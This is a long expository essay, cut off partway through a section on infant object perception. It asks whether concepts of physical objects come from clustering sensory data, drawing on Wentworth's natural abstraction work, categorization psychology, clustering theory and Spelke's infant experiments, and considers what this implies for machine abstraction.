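# Whether concepts of physical objects come from clustering sensory patterns, and what that implies for machine abstraction

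## The problem of pointing to a flower

A person's concept of a physical object, such as a flower, is whatever in their mind lets them recognize flowers, keep track of a particular one, and apply what they have learned from some flowers to a new one. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked where such concepts come from. One family of answers starts from experience, with the mind grouping patterns that recur in its sensory data. Another starts from the world, where some bundles of matter hold together over time and most do not, so any learner trying to predict what happens next has reason to track the same bundles. The question interests artificial intelligence researchers because a machine might predict its surroundings very well and still divide them into things that no human would pick out.

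A concrete version of the question comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Pointing to a Flower*, John Wentworth (2020) imagined a garden simulated down to individual molecules. The starting state includes a flower, and a user draws a boundary around it at time zero, then gives no further input. The task is to write code that can, at any later time, compute a box enclosing that flower, render a picture of it without the background, and list every particle in it.

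Nothing in the simulation is labeled "flower", and the flower is hard to track. Most of its molecules are replaced over time. It moves, grows, blooms and wilts, and the flowers beside it may look just like it. The code should still capture roughly what a human means by "this flower", though it may return an error once the flower has rotted away.

The easy answers fail quickly. A list of the molecules present at time zero goes out of date as they turn over, and a fixed region of space is no use once the flower moves. Code that searches for whatever looks like the original will lose the flower when it wilts, or jump to a neighbor. Tracking a connected region of high density works until someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water. Wentworth even tried "membranes that contain this DNA, plus a few microns around them", which fails under expansion microscopy, a technique that swells a specimen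 so that a microscope can resolve finer detail. The cells burst, and he takes the result to be the same flower. (Not everyone will share that intuition. The DNA definition is also useless for a chair, and it cannot separate two clones.)

It is unclear whether the task has a right answer. In the discussion under *Pointing to a Flower*, a commenter argued that what counts as the same flower depends on why someone is tracking it, and cited the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. Wentworth replied that the code can be correct even where the flower's identity is ambiguous, because it should find several candidates wherever people see several reasonable ones. That seems right, but it makes the test harder to pass, since the code must also match people's uncertainty about what counts as the flower.

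### Two answers

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain and AI safety, replied under Wentworth's post that he thought the brain treats a flower as an "instance of a recurring pattern in the data, defined by clustering". Clustering sorts items into groups whose members are more similar to one another than to items outside the group. Byrnes added that people can also easily combine patterns they already know, so someone familiar with rubber and wine glasses would immediately recognize a rubber wine glass, even if they had never seen one. He acknowledged that a full account might need more than this.

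Wentworth had already listed clustering among the approaches that fail, because the garden may contain no other flowers and because people can recognize a weird object unlike anything they have seen before. He proposed defining the flower by its low-level structure, meaning the detailed arrangement of its small parts, such as the relative positions of its cells. Molecules come and go, but that arrangement mostly stays the same. The right boundary is the one that moves with the arrangement, which Wentworth expressed as a condition on how much information about the inside is relevant to things far away. The definition does not refer to other flowers or to a human observer. He said the proposal could be formalized but that he had not yet done so.

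Byrnes was suspicious of the proposal because, if the brain finds flowers by clustering, a totally different method should not reliably give the same results. He argued that either the method would return many objects that humans find unintuitive, or its designer had unknowingly built human intuition into it. However, he said he could not point to any particular error in the proposal.

The dilemma has force because Wentworth's own standard of success is the human notion of a flower. Intuition could also enter through the method itself, since a human draws the first boundary and, as Wentworth conceded in the comments, someone has to choose which "far-away" things matter. But the dilemma overlooks the possibility that clustering and Wentworth's method could agree because both respond to the same structure in the garden. A mercury thermometer and an infrared one work on different principles,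 yet they agree because both respond to temperature. Much of the dispute is about whether flowers are enough like temperature for this to work.

### What the dispute is about

Byrnes and Wentworth were partly answering different questions. Byrnes's claim is about how people come to have the concept, which is a question for psychology and neuroscience. Experiments on infants and adults provide direct evidence about it.

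A concept can be learned entirely from appearances and still refer to something behind them, so Byrnes's account of how concepts are learned and Wentworth's account of what they refer to could both be right. In the comments on a later post about the same program, Wentworth gave the example of the first people to look at wood under a microscope. They found that it consists of cells, but they did not conclude that the things they had been calling trees were really some other thing, "cell-trees". Their concept had been about the trees all along, including the parts nobody knew about. *The Pointers Problem*, another post from the same line of work, makes a similar point about happiness. A person who wants others to be happy wants them actually to be happy, and would not settle for their looking happy to her.

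A third question is whether another kind of learner would share the concept. This question matters most for machines, and the answers to the other two do not settle it. Two learners might both cluster and end up with different clusters because they have different senses or different tasks. A commenter in the same discussion brought up traditional Polynesian navigators, who plot a voyage by the apparent motion of a reference island that may not exist. Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding the navigators, and the navigators had as much trouble with Western maps, even though both groups had human brains and sailed on the same kind of ocean.

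Wentworth's fuller position, the natural abstraction hypothesis, splits along similar lines. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* he divided it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself holds the information that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
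- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

None of these three claims describes how people acquire a concept, so all three could be true even if Byrnes's clustering story is entirely correct. His dilemma challenges the human-compatibility claim. If that claim failed, compact summaries might still exist and machines might still converge on them, but those summaries would be the wrong ones for talking to people.

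### This flower and flowers in general

Wentworth's code has to follow one particular object through time, while Byrnes's formula most naturally describes a category with many members. This difference explains some of the tension between them. A learner that clusters many flowers together can recognize something as a flower but can't yet tell which flower it is. Following the structure of one flower solves that problem, but doesn't explain why that plant and the one beside it both count as flowers.

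The distinction came up when another commenter suggested that neural networks had nearly solved the problem, since they recognize flowers in images. Wentworth answered that such networks cannot tell apart two flowers that look alike without further training for that task, and that they distinguish flowers only by looks. The commenter pointed to commercial systems that identify faces they never trained on, and to trackers that use history and continuity to tell twins apart. This is a fair reply to any blanket claim about what trained systems can do, but it also rather supports the distinction. A tracker separates twins by the path each one took, and a classifier of single images does not have that information about individuals.

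A defender of clustering could reply that the items in a cluster can be successive glimpses of one flower rather than different flowers, so a garden with a single flower offers plenty of data. Wentworth's counterexample would then count against clustering as a theory of kinds but leave it possible as a theory of individuals, provided that glimpses of one flower are more alike than glimpses of two similar flowers. This condition often fails if the learner can use only appearance.

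Concepts also need to be distinguished from words. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word. A yes-or-no example ("that's a flower", "that isn't") can at best halve a set of equally likely candidates, so with a thousand candidate meanings, about ten well-chosen examples are enough. But if any collection of particles could be a meaning, a scene of only a thousand particles would offer 2^1000 candidates, and the child would need a thousand examples to learn one word.

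The argument shows that the candidates must be few, or at least that a few must be far more likely than the rest, but it does not show what narrows them down. Clustering before the child learns to speak would do so, as would inborn expectations about objects, or structure in the world that any learner would find. People also understand phrases for which they have no ready-made concept, such as "the north half of this flower", which Wentworth doubts any culture has a single word for.

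### Coins, bits and hidden causes

Both sides rely on a little probability theory, which we can explain with two coins. Suppose a drawer holds two coins that look the same, but one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone takes a coin at random, keeps it hidden, tosses it twice and calls out the results.

The coin's identity is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the listener infers because it explains a pattern in what they do observe. A model that uses the coin's identity to assign probabilities to the tosses is a generative model.

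Before the first toss, the chance of heads is 50%. If the first toss lands heads, the listener should be 90% sure that the coin is the one that favors heads, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. So the tosses are not independent. But if the listener looks at the coin and sees that it is the one that favors heads, the chance of heads on the second toss is 90% whatever happened on the first. The tosses are conditionally independent given the coin, because they are related only through which coin is being tossed.

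Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values x. The second toss starts with an entropy of 1 bit. After the listener hears the first toss, the odds for the second are 82 to 18 in favor of the same result, and its entropy falls to about 0.68 bits. The difference, about 0.32 bits, is the mutual information between the tosses, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X after learning Y. If the listener already knows which coin is being tossed, the mutual information between the tosses is zero.

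By the same measure, one toss cuts the listener's uncertainty about which coin it is from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, and ten tosses cut it to about 0.003. Two listeners who heard separate runs of ten tosses would almost certainly name the same coin.

At least, they would if both thought in terms of coins. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a version of this example in which Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a big neural network. The two would offer roughly the same odds on any bet, but Bob's model need not contain anything that looks like a die. Models can agree on every testable prediction and have completely different internal structures, a difficulty Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine.

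Statisticians routinely call a coin's bias "latent", but the word sounds odd when applied to a ball or a flower, which anyone can see. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to Wentworth's framework, defends this usage for both individual objects and kinds. Nobody observes balls in general, and even with a particular ball, a person receives a series of visual and tactile data and infers a single lasting thing from it. A textbook chapter, *Visual Development and Object Recognition*, similarly describes vision as inference from light on the retina to what is out in the world. A pile of trash could in principle cast a human-shaped shadow. Piles of trash may well be more common than people, but they rarely cast that shadow, so a person is the better guess. If the shadow turns formless when the object rotates, trash becomes the better guess. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*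 claims only that a probabilistic model often approximates the brain's behavior well, which doesn't require the brain to store tables of probabilities.

Wentworth used these tools to answer Byrnes. He does not know the low-level structure of the flower outside his apartment, yet he expects the pattern of its veins to be roughly the same today as yesterday. He argued that this expectation is justified because a persistent hidden structure explains the regularities in what he sees, much as the coin explains the run of heads. A learner that clusters in a "roughly-Bayesian" way, by comparing hypotheses about hidden causes, would find that structure by itself, and his definition refers to it directly. Byrnes agreed that persistent structure often causes recurring patterns, but asked whether the two always occur together, and offered "grammar" and "running" as patterns without such an underlying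 object. Wentworth agreed about those two examples.

The argument depends heavily on the term "roughly-Bayesian". Many clustering procedures sort items by distance without inferring hidden causes, and a brain that used one of them would have no particular reason to arrive at the arrangement of a flower's cells.

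## What it means for a concept to be a cluster

Whether a clustering procedure sorts items by distance or infers hidden causes, it starts by turning each item into a list of measurements.

### Points in thingspace

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and AI, describes concepts as clusters in his essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*. Thingspace is an imaginary space with a dimension for every characteristic an object could have, such as its mass, its volume, its color and each base in its DNA. Each robin is a single point in this space. Robins resemble one another, so their points lie close together, near those of sparrows, canaries and pigeons. Eagles and falcons form another group nearby, and penguins and ostriches lie farther out. The concept "bird" covers all of these groups but fits the crowded middle best. Yudkowsky holds that the clusters came first and that people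 formed the category by observing them.

Things belong to a cluster because they have enough in common with its other members, so a cluster doesn't need conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. Penguins, for example, belong with other birds even though they don't fly. On the older view, which philosophers usually trace to Aristotle, a concept is a definition made up of such conditions. Yudkowsky argues that "feathered flying things" is still a useful definition of birds, even though it leaves out penguins, because its purpose is to lead a listener to the right cluster.

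Another of his examples is weaker evidence against definitions. If humans had ten fingers by definition, then Fred, who has nine, would not be human, yet people conclude that he is a nine-fingered human. But someone who believes concepts have definitions would never include ten fingers in the definition of a human, because the number of fingers is not essential to being one. Better evidence would come from collecting the features people associate with a category and finding that none of them could be part of its definition.

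### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, collected features for six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They were testing the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the things a word refers to need not all have something in common, but may be related more like members of a family. For example, if letters stand for features, four items with the features AB, BC, CD and DE each share a feature with a neighbor, but no feature appears in all four.

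The experimenters chose 20 items from each category, ranging from obvious members to doubtful ones (for furniture, from chair to telephone). They asked each of 400 students to list the features of six items, with 90 seconds per item. In two of the categories, no feature was true of all 20 items. In each of the other four, only one feature was, and it was usually a poor basis for a definition. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of bread.

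Rosch and Mervis then gave each feature a score from 1 to 20, the number of items in the category that had it. Each item's score was the total of its features' scores, so items with many common features scored highly. Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common, while the five least typical had two. For fruit the numbers were 16 and zero. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has a common feature, even when they cannot name one, because they are thinking of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

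The pattern also held for narrower categories. When students worked from pictures of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, the correlations ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. These categories had many more features that every member shared than furniture or vehicles did, so the case against definitions is weaker for "chair" than for "furniture".

None of this shows that people acquire categories by clustering, and Rosch and Mervis did not claim that it does. The students already knew the words, and knowing that an olive counts as a fruit may have influenced what they listed for it. A category can also have both typical examples and a definition. Someone could think 4 is a better example of an even number than 7,318 and still know exactly which numbers are even.

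Another experiment avoided that last problem by asking directly about membership. *Natural categories* (1978) reports on 30 students who judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in each of two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. For intermediate cases such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. We would expect this result if the category had no sharp boundary, although people with a definition in mind could also be unsure how to apply it.

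Family resemblance is a looser condition than clustering. In the set AB, BC, CD, DE, the first and last items have nothing in common and belong together only through the items between them. A clustering method that links neighbors would put all four in one group, while a method that requires every member to be close to a center might split them. The claim that a concept is a cluster is therefore incomplete without specifying the kind of cluster.

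### Trees, rings and dimensions

Similarity can also take the form of a tree, with groups inside groups, rather than a list of clusters that puts each item in only one group. In a tree, the same plant can be a rose, a flower and a living thing. Rosch and Mervis argue that one level of such a tree is special because it is where an object's features best predict its category. "Chair" is at this level. It lies between "furniture", whose members share few features, and "kitchen chair", whose members share most of their features with living-room chairs.

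Other things vary smoothly, with no gaps between groups. In *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, Scholz (2025) discusses the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's treatment of color as a three-dimensional space of hue, saturation and brightness. "Green" is a region of this space, and Gärdenfors requires a natural concept to be convex, meaning that anything between two greens is also green. The region needs no empty space around it, so a person can have a concept of green even though green shades continuously into blue.

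Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, pointed out that standard algorithms usually look for a single form of structure, which the person running them chooses. An algorithm that looks for clusters will return clusters even from a smooth spread of colors. Their more flexible program looked for a network with few connections that still explained the items' features. Given 33 animals and 102 features, it produced something close to a tree. It arranged colors in a ring, and 13 Supreme Court justices roughly along a line from liberal to conservative.

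People also seem to use more than one form to organize what they know. Lake and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged how strongly a fact about some mammals supported the same fact about others, such as whether horses need biotin to make hemoglobin, given that cows and chimps do. A tree predicted these judgments better than a two-dimensional map, but the map did better for questions about which artifacts lay buried under which American cities. So concepts cannot all be clusters, but clustering may still be a good account of "flower", since flowers have many features that tend to occur together.

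### Clusters as hidden causes

The mixture model is the version of clustering that matters most for Wentworth's reply to Byrnes. It is a generative model in which each item's kind is a latent variable, like the coin in the earlier example. For example, a garden might have two equally common kinds of flower. Petals average 2 cm in the first kind and 5 cm in the second, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 cm in each. Stems average 20 cm and 50 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each.

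To generate a flower, the model picks a kind at random, then draws a petal length and a stem height separately from that kind's bell curves. The probability density for any combination is

p(petal, stem) = ½ N(petal; 2, 1) N(stem; 20, 10) + ½ N(petal; 5, 1) N(stem; 50, 10),

where N(x; μ, σ) is the height at x of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Suppose a gardener finds a loose petal 3 cm long, which is one standard deviation from the first kind's average and two from the second's. The height of a bell curve is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations from the mean, so the odds in favor of the first kind are e^(−1/2) to e^(−2), or about 4.5 to 1. That is a probability of about 0.82. Then she finds the stem, which is 40 cm tall. This is two standard deviations from the first kind's average and one from the second's, so it favors the second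 kind by the same 4.5 to 1, and the probability returns to 0.5.

If the flower were assigned to the kind with the nearest center, the result would depend on the units. With both measurements in centimeters, the flower is about 10 units from the center of the second kind and 20 from the center of the first, because the differences in stem height are much larger than those in petal length. With petals in millimeters and stems in decimeters, these distances are reversed and the flower joins the first kind. The mixture model gives 0.5 in any units because it measures each difference in standard deviations.

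The gardener could multiply the two odds only because petal and stem are independent once the kind is known. Suppose she had recorded the stem height in both centimeters and inches, and a model treated these as independent features. The stem would count double, and the probability of the first kind would fall to 0.18. Yudkowsky's thingspace has the same kind of repetition, since it has separate dimensions for mass, volume and density, any two of which determine the third. A learner has to account for such overlaps, or its conclusions will depend on how many times it measured the same thing.

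### Finding the clusters

So far the gardener knew the averages. A learner facing an unlabeled garden has to work them out, which looks circular, because it needs the averages to sort the flowers and the sorted flowers to compute the averages. The usual way around this is a loop that statisticians call expectation–maximization:

1. Guess an average for each cluster.
2. For each flower, use these guesses to compute the probability that it belongs to each cluster, as with the 3 cm petal.
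3. Recompute each cluster's average from all the flowers, giving each flower a weight equal to its probability of belonging.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the averages stop moving.

A learner can group six flowers, with petals of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 cm, into two kinds by estimating the average petal length of each kind. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats the kinds as equally common and fixes the standard deviation within each at 1 cm. With poor starting guesses of 3 and 4 cm for the averages, the 1.5 cm petal is 88% likely to belong to the first kind, and the 5.5 cm petal 12% likely. Recomputing the averages with these probabilities as weights moves them to 2.52 and 4.48 cm. The next round gives 2.16 and 4.84, and they settle at about 2.05 and 4.95. A fuller version updates the standard deviations and the proportions of the two kinds in the same way.

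The loop can fail if both guesses start at the same value, because every flower is then equally likely to belong to either cluster and the two averages never separate. In *Rational approximations to rational models*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010) describe an alternative called Gibbs sampling, which assigns items to clusters at random, then goes through them one by one, redrawing each assignment according to its probability given all the others. After many rounds, the assignments that come up most often are the most probable ones. No learner could check every possibility, since even ten objects can be divided into clusters in 115,975 ways.

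Clusters in this sense can overlap so much that they form a single hump. Two equally common bell curves with the same spread produce two humps only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Here they are three apart, so the petal lengths show a dip in the middle. If they were less than two apart, there would still be two kinds in the garden but only one hump, and the learner would need other features to tell the kinds apart.

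### When an item starts a new cluster

The loop above began with the number of clusters, but nobody tells a child that number. The psychologist John Anderson proposed a rule for working it out as items arrive, called the rational model of categorization (1991). Sanborn and colleagues explain that the model falls between two older theories. Prototype theories in effect give each category one cluster, while exemplar theories give every remembered item its own. In Anderson's model, the number of clusters depends on the data.

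When a new item arrives after n earlier ones, the model first assigns probabilities without looking at the item's features:

- an existing cluster with M members gets cM / ((1 − c) + cn)
- a new cluster gets (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + cn)

The number c, between 0 and 1, is the chance that two items share a cluster before the learner knows anything about them. A new item is more likely to join a large cluster than a small one, and less likely to start a new cluster as the learner sees more items. The model then multiplies each of these probabilities by how well the item's features fit the cluster, and assigns the item to the cluster with the highest result.

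Suppose a learner has seen nine flowers and put six in cluster A, with petals averaging 2 cm, and three in cluster B, averaging 5 cm. With c = 0.5, the starting probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for something new. Let the standard deviation again be 1 cm. For an unseen kind, suppose that any petal length from 0 to 20 cm is equally likely, which gives a density of 0.05 per centimeter. (Anderson's model handles the unseen kind in a more general way, by averaging over what it might be like.)

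For a 3 cm petal, the results are 0.6 × 0.242 = 0.145 for A, 0.3 × 0.054 = 0.016 for B and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for a new cluster. Rescaled to add up to one, these give A a probability of 0.87. For an 8 cm petal, the result for A is negligible, B gets about 0.0013 and a new cluster gets 0.005, so the flower starts a new cluster, with a probability of 0.79. A learner with c = 0.9 would be less likely to start a new cluster and would put the same flower in B, with a probability of 0.71.

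Anderson's procedure never revises an assignment, so the order in which items arrive can change the clusters. In this example, c is still 0.5, the spread and density are the same as before, and each cluster's average is the average of its members so far. If petals of 2, 3.5 and 5 cm arrive in that order, the second joins the first, which moves the cluster's average to 2.75, and the third is then just close enough to join too. If the 5 cm petal arrives second, it is too far from the first and starts its own cluster, so the learner ends up with two. Sanborn and colleagues point out that this sensitivity comes from Anderson's shortcut, since order makes no difference in the underlying probability model.

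There are also other candidates for the rule. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) propose that people learn the categories that have the most mutual information with the features of what they experience. MacLellan and colleagues also replace Anderson's flat list of clusters with a hierarchy. A later section compares such models with people.

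### Clusters depend on features

All of these methods need a list of features, and this is the basis of the main objection to the view that a concept is just a cluster the learner finds in the data. We can set it out as follows:

1. Which items form a cluster depends on how similar they are.
2. How similar they are depends on which features the learner compares and how much weight each one gets.
3. The items do not determine which features to compare or how to weigh them.
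4. Different reasonable choices give different clusters.
5. So the items do not determine the clusters, and the learner must bring something else to them.

The first premise is close to a definition, and the example of petals measured in millimeters illustrates the second. The third is the most open to challenge, because comparing the items on every property they have, and counting all the properties equally, seems to be a neutral choice.

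The ugly duckling theorem, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe published in the 1960s, shows that if similarity is the number of shared properties, and every possible property counts, then every pair of things is equally similar. With two swans and a duckling, each possible property picks out one of eight groups, from none of the birds to all three. The two swans appear together in exactly two groups, the one with just the swans and the one with all three birds. A swan and the duckling also appear together in exactly two. For n items there are 2ⁿ groups, and any two items appear together in 2ⁿ⁻² of them. By this measure, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other.

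Watanabe's theorem assumes that any logical combination of features is a property and that all properties count equally. Most of these properties seem silly. Suppose a white swan is first in line, another white swan is second and the gray duckling is third. The first swan and the duckling share the property "white if and only if first in line", which the second swan lacks, but nobody would count that as a real resemblance. The theorem shows only that counting properties this way cannot rank the birds by similarity. If some properties count for more than others, the two swans can be more alike than a swan and the duckling.

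Simplicity cannot supply the weights, because which properties are simple depends on the starting vocabulary. Someone whose basic terms were "white" and "white if and only if first" would have to define "first" by combining them. A learner therefore needs some reason other than a count of properties to prefer our vocabulary to theirs.

### Fish or mammals

Premise 4 is easier to defend, because real animals provide examples. A dolphin, like a salmon, lives in water, has fins, is streamlined and has no legs. Like a cow, it has lungs, is warm-blooded, bears live young and feeds them milk. The dolphin clusters with fish on the first four features and with mammals on the second four. On all eight, it is tied between the two, and one more feature shared with either animal would break the tie.

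The dolphin shares far more features with the cow than with fish, including its bones, its blood chemistry and most of its DNA. This suggests that "mammal" supports more predictions than "sea creature", but "sea creature" is still a real grouping. Lake and colleagues' program used 102 features covering habitat as well as anatomy and biology, and it connected the dolphin, whale and seal both to other mammals and to fish. A single tree had to leave out some of those connections.

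This also bears on Yudkowsky's claim that the structure of the world comes first. He arranged the birds in thingspace using a measure of distance that matches the similarities humans perceive as closely as possible, so it is not surprising that the groups match human categories. Byrnes had the same worry about Wentworth's method, but here it is easy to see that human intuition entered through the distance measure.

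### Kleinberg's theorem

Suppose the learner has somehow settled on the features and knows how far apart every pair of items is. Even then the clusters may not be fixed. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved this in 2002 for any method that takes a table of distances between a finite number of items, at least two, and divides the items into groups. He considered three requirements:

- Scale-invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
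- Richness: any grouping of the items is possible, given suitable distances.
- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together, or items in different groups move farther apart, the groups stay the same.

Kleinberg's impossibility theorem is that no clustering method satisfies scale-invariance, richness and consistency together. Suppose a method did. Richness implies that some table of distances leads it to put every item in its own group. Consistency implies that it must still do so if the distances grow, so it separates all the items whenever every distance is large enough. Any table can be scaled up until all its distances are that large, and scale-invariance implies that this doesn't change the groups. The method would therefore always separate all the items, which contradicts richness.

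Any two of the requirements are compatible. A method that joins the closest items first, then the next closest, needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping at a set number of groups violates richness. Stopping at a set distance violates scale-invariance. Our version of Anderson's rule also violates scale-invariance, because it fixes the spread at 1 cm. It would group petals of 2 and 3.5 cm, but doubling the lengths to 4 and 7 cm would separate them. Stopping at a set fraction of the largest distance violates consistency.

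The theorem is less damaging than it may sound, because consistency is not obviously desirable. Suppose six plants form one group, and then each half contracts into its own tight bunch. No two of the plants have moved apart, so consistency requires the method to keep them as one group, but a person might reasonably see two. Kleinberg's result does mean that a method must make some choice, such as one about scale or number, before it sees the items, and that two learners could choose differently, but it does not show that clusters are arbitrary.

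### Interests

Zack Davis, who has written several essays on categories, accepts premise 4 but denies that it makes clusters arbitrary. In an exchange with Wentworth, he argued that a person's interests determine which features are worth predicting, and that the world then determines the clusters. Dolphins belong with fish on one choice of features and with mammals on another, without contradiction. Someone designing a net and someone treating a sick dolphin care about different features, but neither decides which animals share them.

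This reply also explains what is wrong with some categories. In Davis's example, a company promotes an employee to "Vice President of Sorting" but changes only the business card. A category based on the card would group people by a feature that predicts nothing else about them, so nobody has a reason to care about it. A good category, such as "mammal", covers many features at once.

This seems largely right as a defense of everyday categories, but how things cluster still depends heavily on people's interests, as Davis noticed. If someone needs to know how large a number is, 2 is closer to 3 than to 12,342, but if she needs to know whether it is even, 2 is just like 12,342 and differs from 3. The clustering method is the same in both cases, and only the choice of feature differs. Davis measured closeness by squared error and acknowledged that he had no proof that this was the right measure.

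*SUSTAIN* (Love, Medin and Gureckis, 2002) presents a model of how people learn categories in which the clusters depend on the learning task as well as on the items. The model starts with few clusters and adds one when something surprising happens, such as feedback that a bat is a mammal after predicting a bird. A learner whose task never distinguished bats from birds would not encounter this surprise and would have no reason to separate them.

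A machine's clusters could therefore be real and still be useless to us. A system that only predicted the weight of harvested plants, for example, might divide a garden by water content. Davis's reply implies that a machine and its users are likely to agree on clusters only where they need to predict enough of the same things.

### Independence

Wentworth goes further by rejecting the third premise. In the same exchange, he agreed with Davis that looking for clusters among ready-made features gets the problem backwards. The world does not come with a list of features, but a learner can construct them from the pattern of dependence and independence among the world's parts.

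Across all the flowers in the garden, petal length and stem height have a correlation of about 0.69, since both tend to be larger in the second kind. Within either kind, the correlation is zero. If the same flowers are divided by whether their petal length is an odd or even number of millimeters, the correlation in each half is still about 0.69. Only the division into kinds explains why long petals go with tall stems. A learner can discover this from these correlations without first preferring either division, so Watanabe's theorem, which treats all properties alike, does not apply.

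Wentworth applies the same idea to features. A camera records brightness values, not petal lengths. The learner would first look for quantities that make groups of pixels independent of one another, then for higher-level quantities that do the same for those, and so on. When Davis asked whether finding regularities in the world was really that easy, Wentworth answered that, roughly speaking, it was.

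This account has two gaps. The first is that independence alone allows too many answers. If the learner knows a flower's exact petal length, then petal length and stem height are trivially independent, but "exact petal length" is not a kind of flower. A later section explains the condition Wentworth has since added, which excludes this case.

The other gap is that independence depends on which quantities the learner starts with. Suppose it recorded each flower's petal length and the ratio of stem height to petal length. Within a single kind, longer petals would go with smaller ratios, because the stem does not grow to match. Knowing the kind would no longer make the two measurements independent, even though the garden and the information about it are the same. Wentworth therefore needs some basic quantities to begin from. He looks for them in separate chunks of the physical world, which is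 much less arbitrary than starting with a list of features that people find salient, but he still has to defend this lower-level choice.

### Evolved senses

A third possibility is that evolution fixed the features. People have much the same eyes, ears and skin, so they start with similar measurements and arrive at similar clusters. Gärdenfors's position, which Scholz calls evolutionary pragmatism, is close to this. On his view, our concepts are relative to practical interests, such as surviving and finding our way around, but they are not arbitrary, because some of the things we try to do in the world fail.

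The structure of the world is surely part of the reason people agree on categories. Tversky and Hemenway note that scholars once regarded categories as conventions that differed from culture to culture, and that later research found regularities across languages and connected them with the structure of the perceived world. But speakers of all languages have human senses and live in the same world, so we cannot tell from the regularities whether the senses or the world produced them.

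The senses also don't supply enough for this reply to work. The eye measures light and has no sensor for petals or milk. Dolphins look like fish, but people came to classify them as mammals by looking inside them and watching how they breed. If the features came only from what is obvious to the senses, it is hard to see why anyone would have reclassified them.

What this reply implies for machines depends on why evolution favored these senses over others. If they were favored because they pick up features that predict many other things about an object, the reply is close to Wentworth's, and a machine with quite different sensors might find the same clusters. If they were favored because they helped our ancestors find food and avoid being eaten, the reply is a version of Davis's in which natural selection determines the interests, and there is less reason to expect a machine that doesn't need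 food to form our categories.

### Which things to cluster

All three replies concern features, but the objection could also be made about the items being clustered. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that thingspace assumes the world is already broken down into things that have attributes. Rosch and Mervis gave their students the names and pictures of separate objects, and each flower in the example garden came with its own measurements. A learner with a camera has to work out which patches of color belong to the same flower before it can measure a petal. It also has to know whether today's flower is the one it measured yesterday, or it may count one flower as several.

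## How people pick out and follow a single object

A learner that compares glimpses only by appearance will often mistake two objects for one, and it will also mistake one object for two. Two daisies from the same packet of seed can look exactly alike, so their glimpses fall into one cluster. A single daisy looks like a white disc from above and a thin line on a stalk from the side, so its glimpses may fall into two clusters. Changing how similar glimpses must be to share a cluster reduces one error but increases the other.

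How much a change in appearance matters also depends on the kind of thing. Xu and Carey (1996) point out in *Infants' Metaphysics* that a plant that has changed size may well be the same plant, but a chair that has changed size must be a different chair. For objects in general, the path matters more. If no unbroken path connects two appearances, adults conclude that they have seen two objects. Even an unbroken path is not always enough. A car follows one through a crusher, but at some point there is no longer a car, only a lump of metal and plastic. Adults therefore use both an object's path and its kind. Experiments can test whether infants use path or kind first.

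### Spelke's principles

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with a general idea of a physical object, which applies equally to cups, ducks and flowers. It rests on three principles:

- Cohesion: an object's parts stay connected as it moves, and it moves separately from other objects.
- Continuity: an object travels along an unbroken path, so it never jumps from one place to another.
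- Contact: one object changes another's motion only by touching it.

None of these principles depends on color, shape or kind, so an infant could use them to follow a flower without knowing what a flower is. Spelke also claims that they are present before learning. This second claim needs more evidence than the claim that infants use them, because a four-month-old baby has already spent hundreds of hours watching things move.

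### The rod behind the block

*Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983) compared this view with two older theories. Gestalt psychologists held that people naturally see the simplest arrangement, so infants should join surfaces that line up and have the same color. Jean Piaget held that infants gradually construct objects by acting on things during their first two years.

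The experiments relied on infants looking less and less at a display they have seen repeatedly, and longer again at one that seems new. In the first experiment, 16 infants of about four months watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once their looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed them a complete rod and two pieces of rod with a gap where the block had been. An infant who had taken the visible ends for a single rod should look longer at the two pieces.

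The infants looked 32.2 seconds longer at the broken rod than they had on their last trial with the block, but only 0.6 seconds longer at the complete one. Another 16 infants had watched a display in which only the top of the rod moved, and they showed no preference (7.9 and 8.2 seconds).

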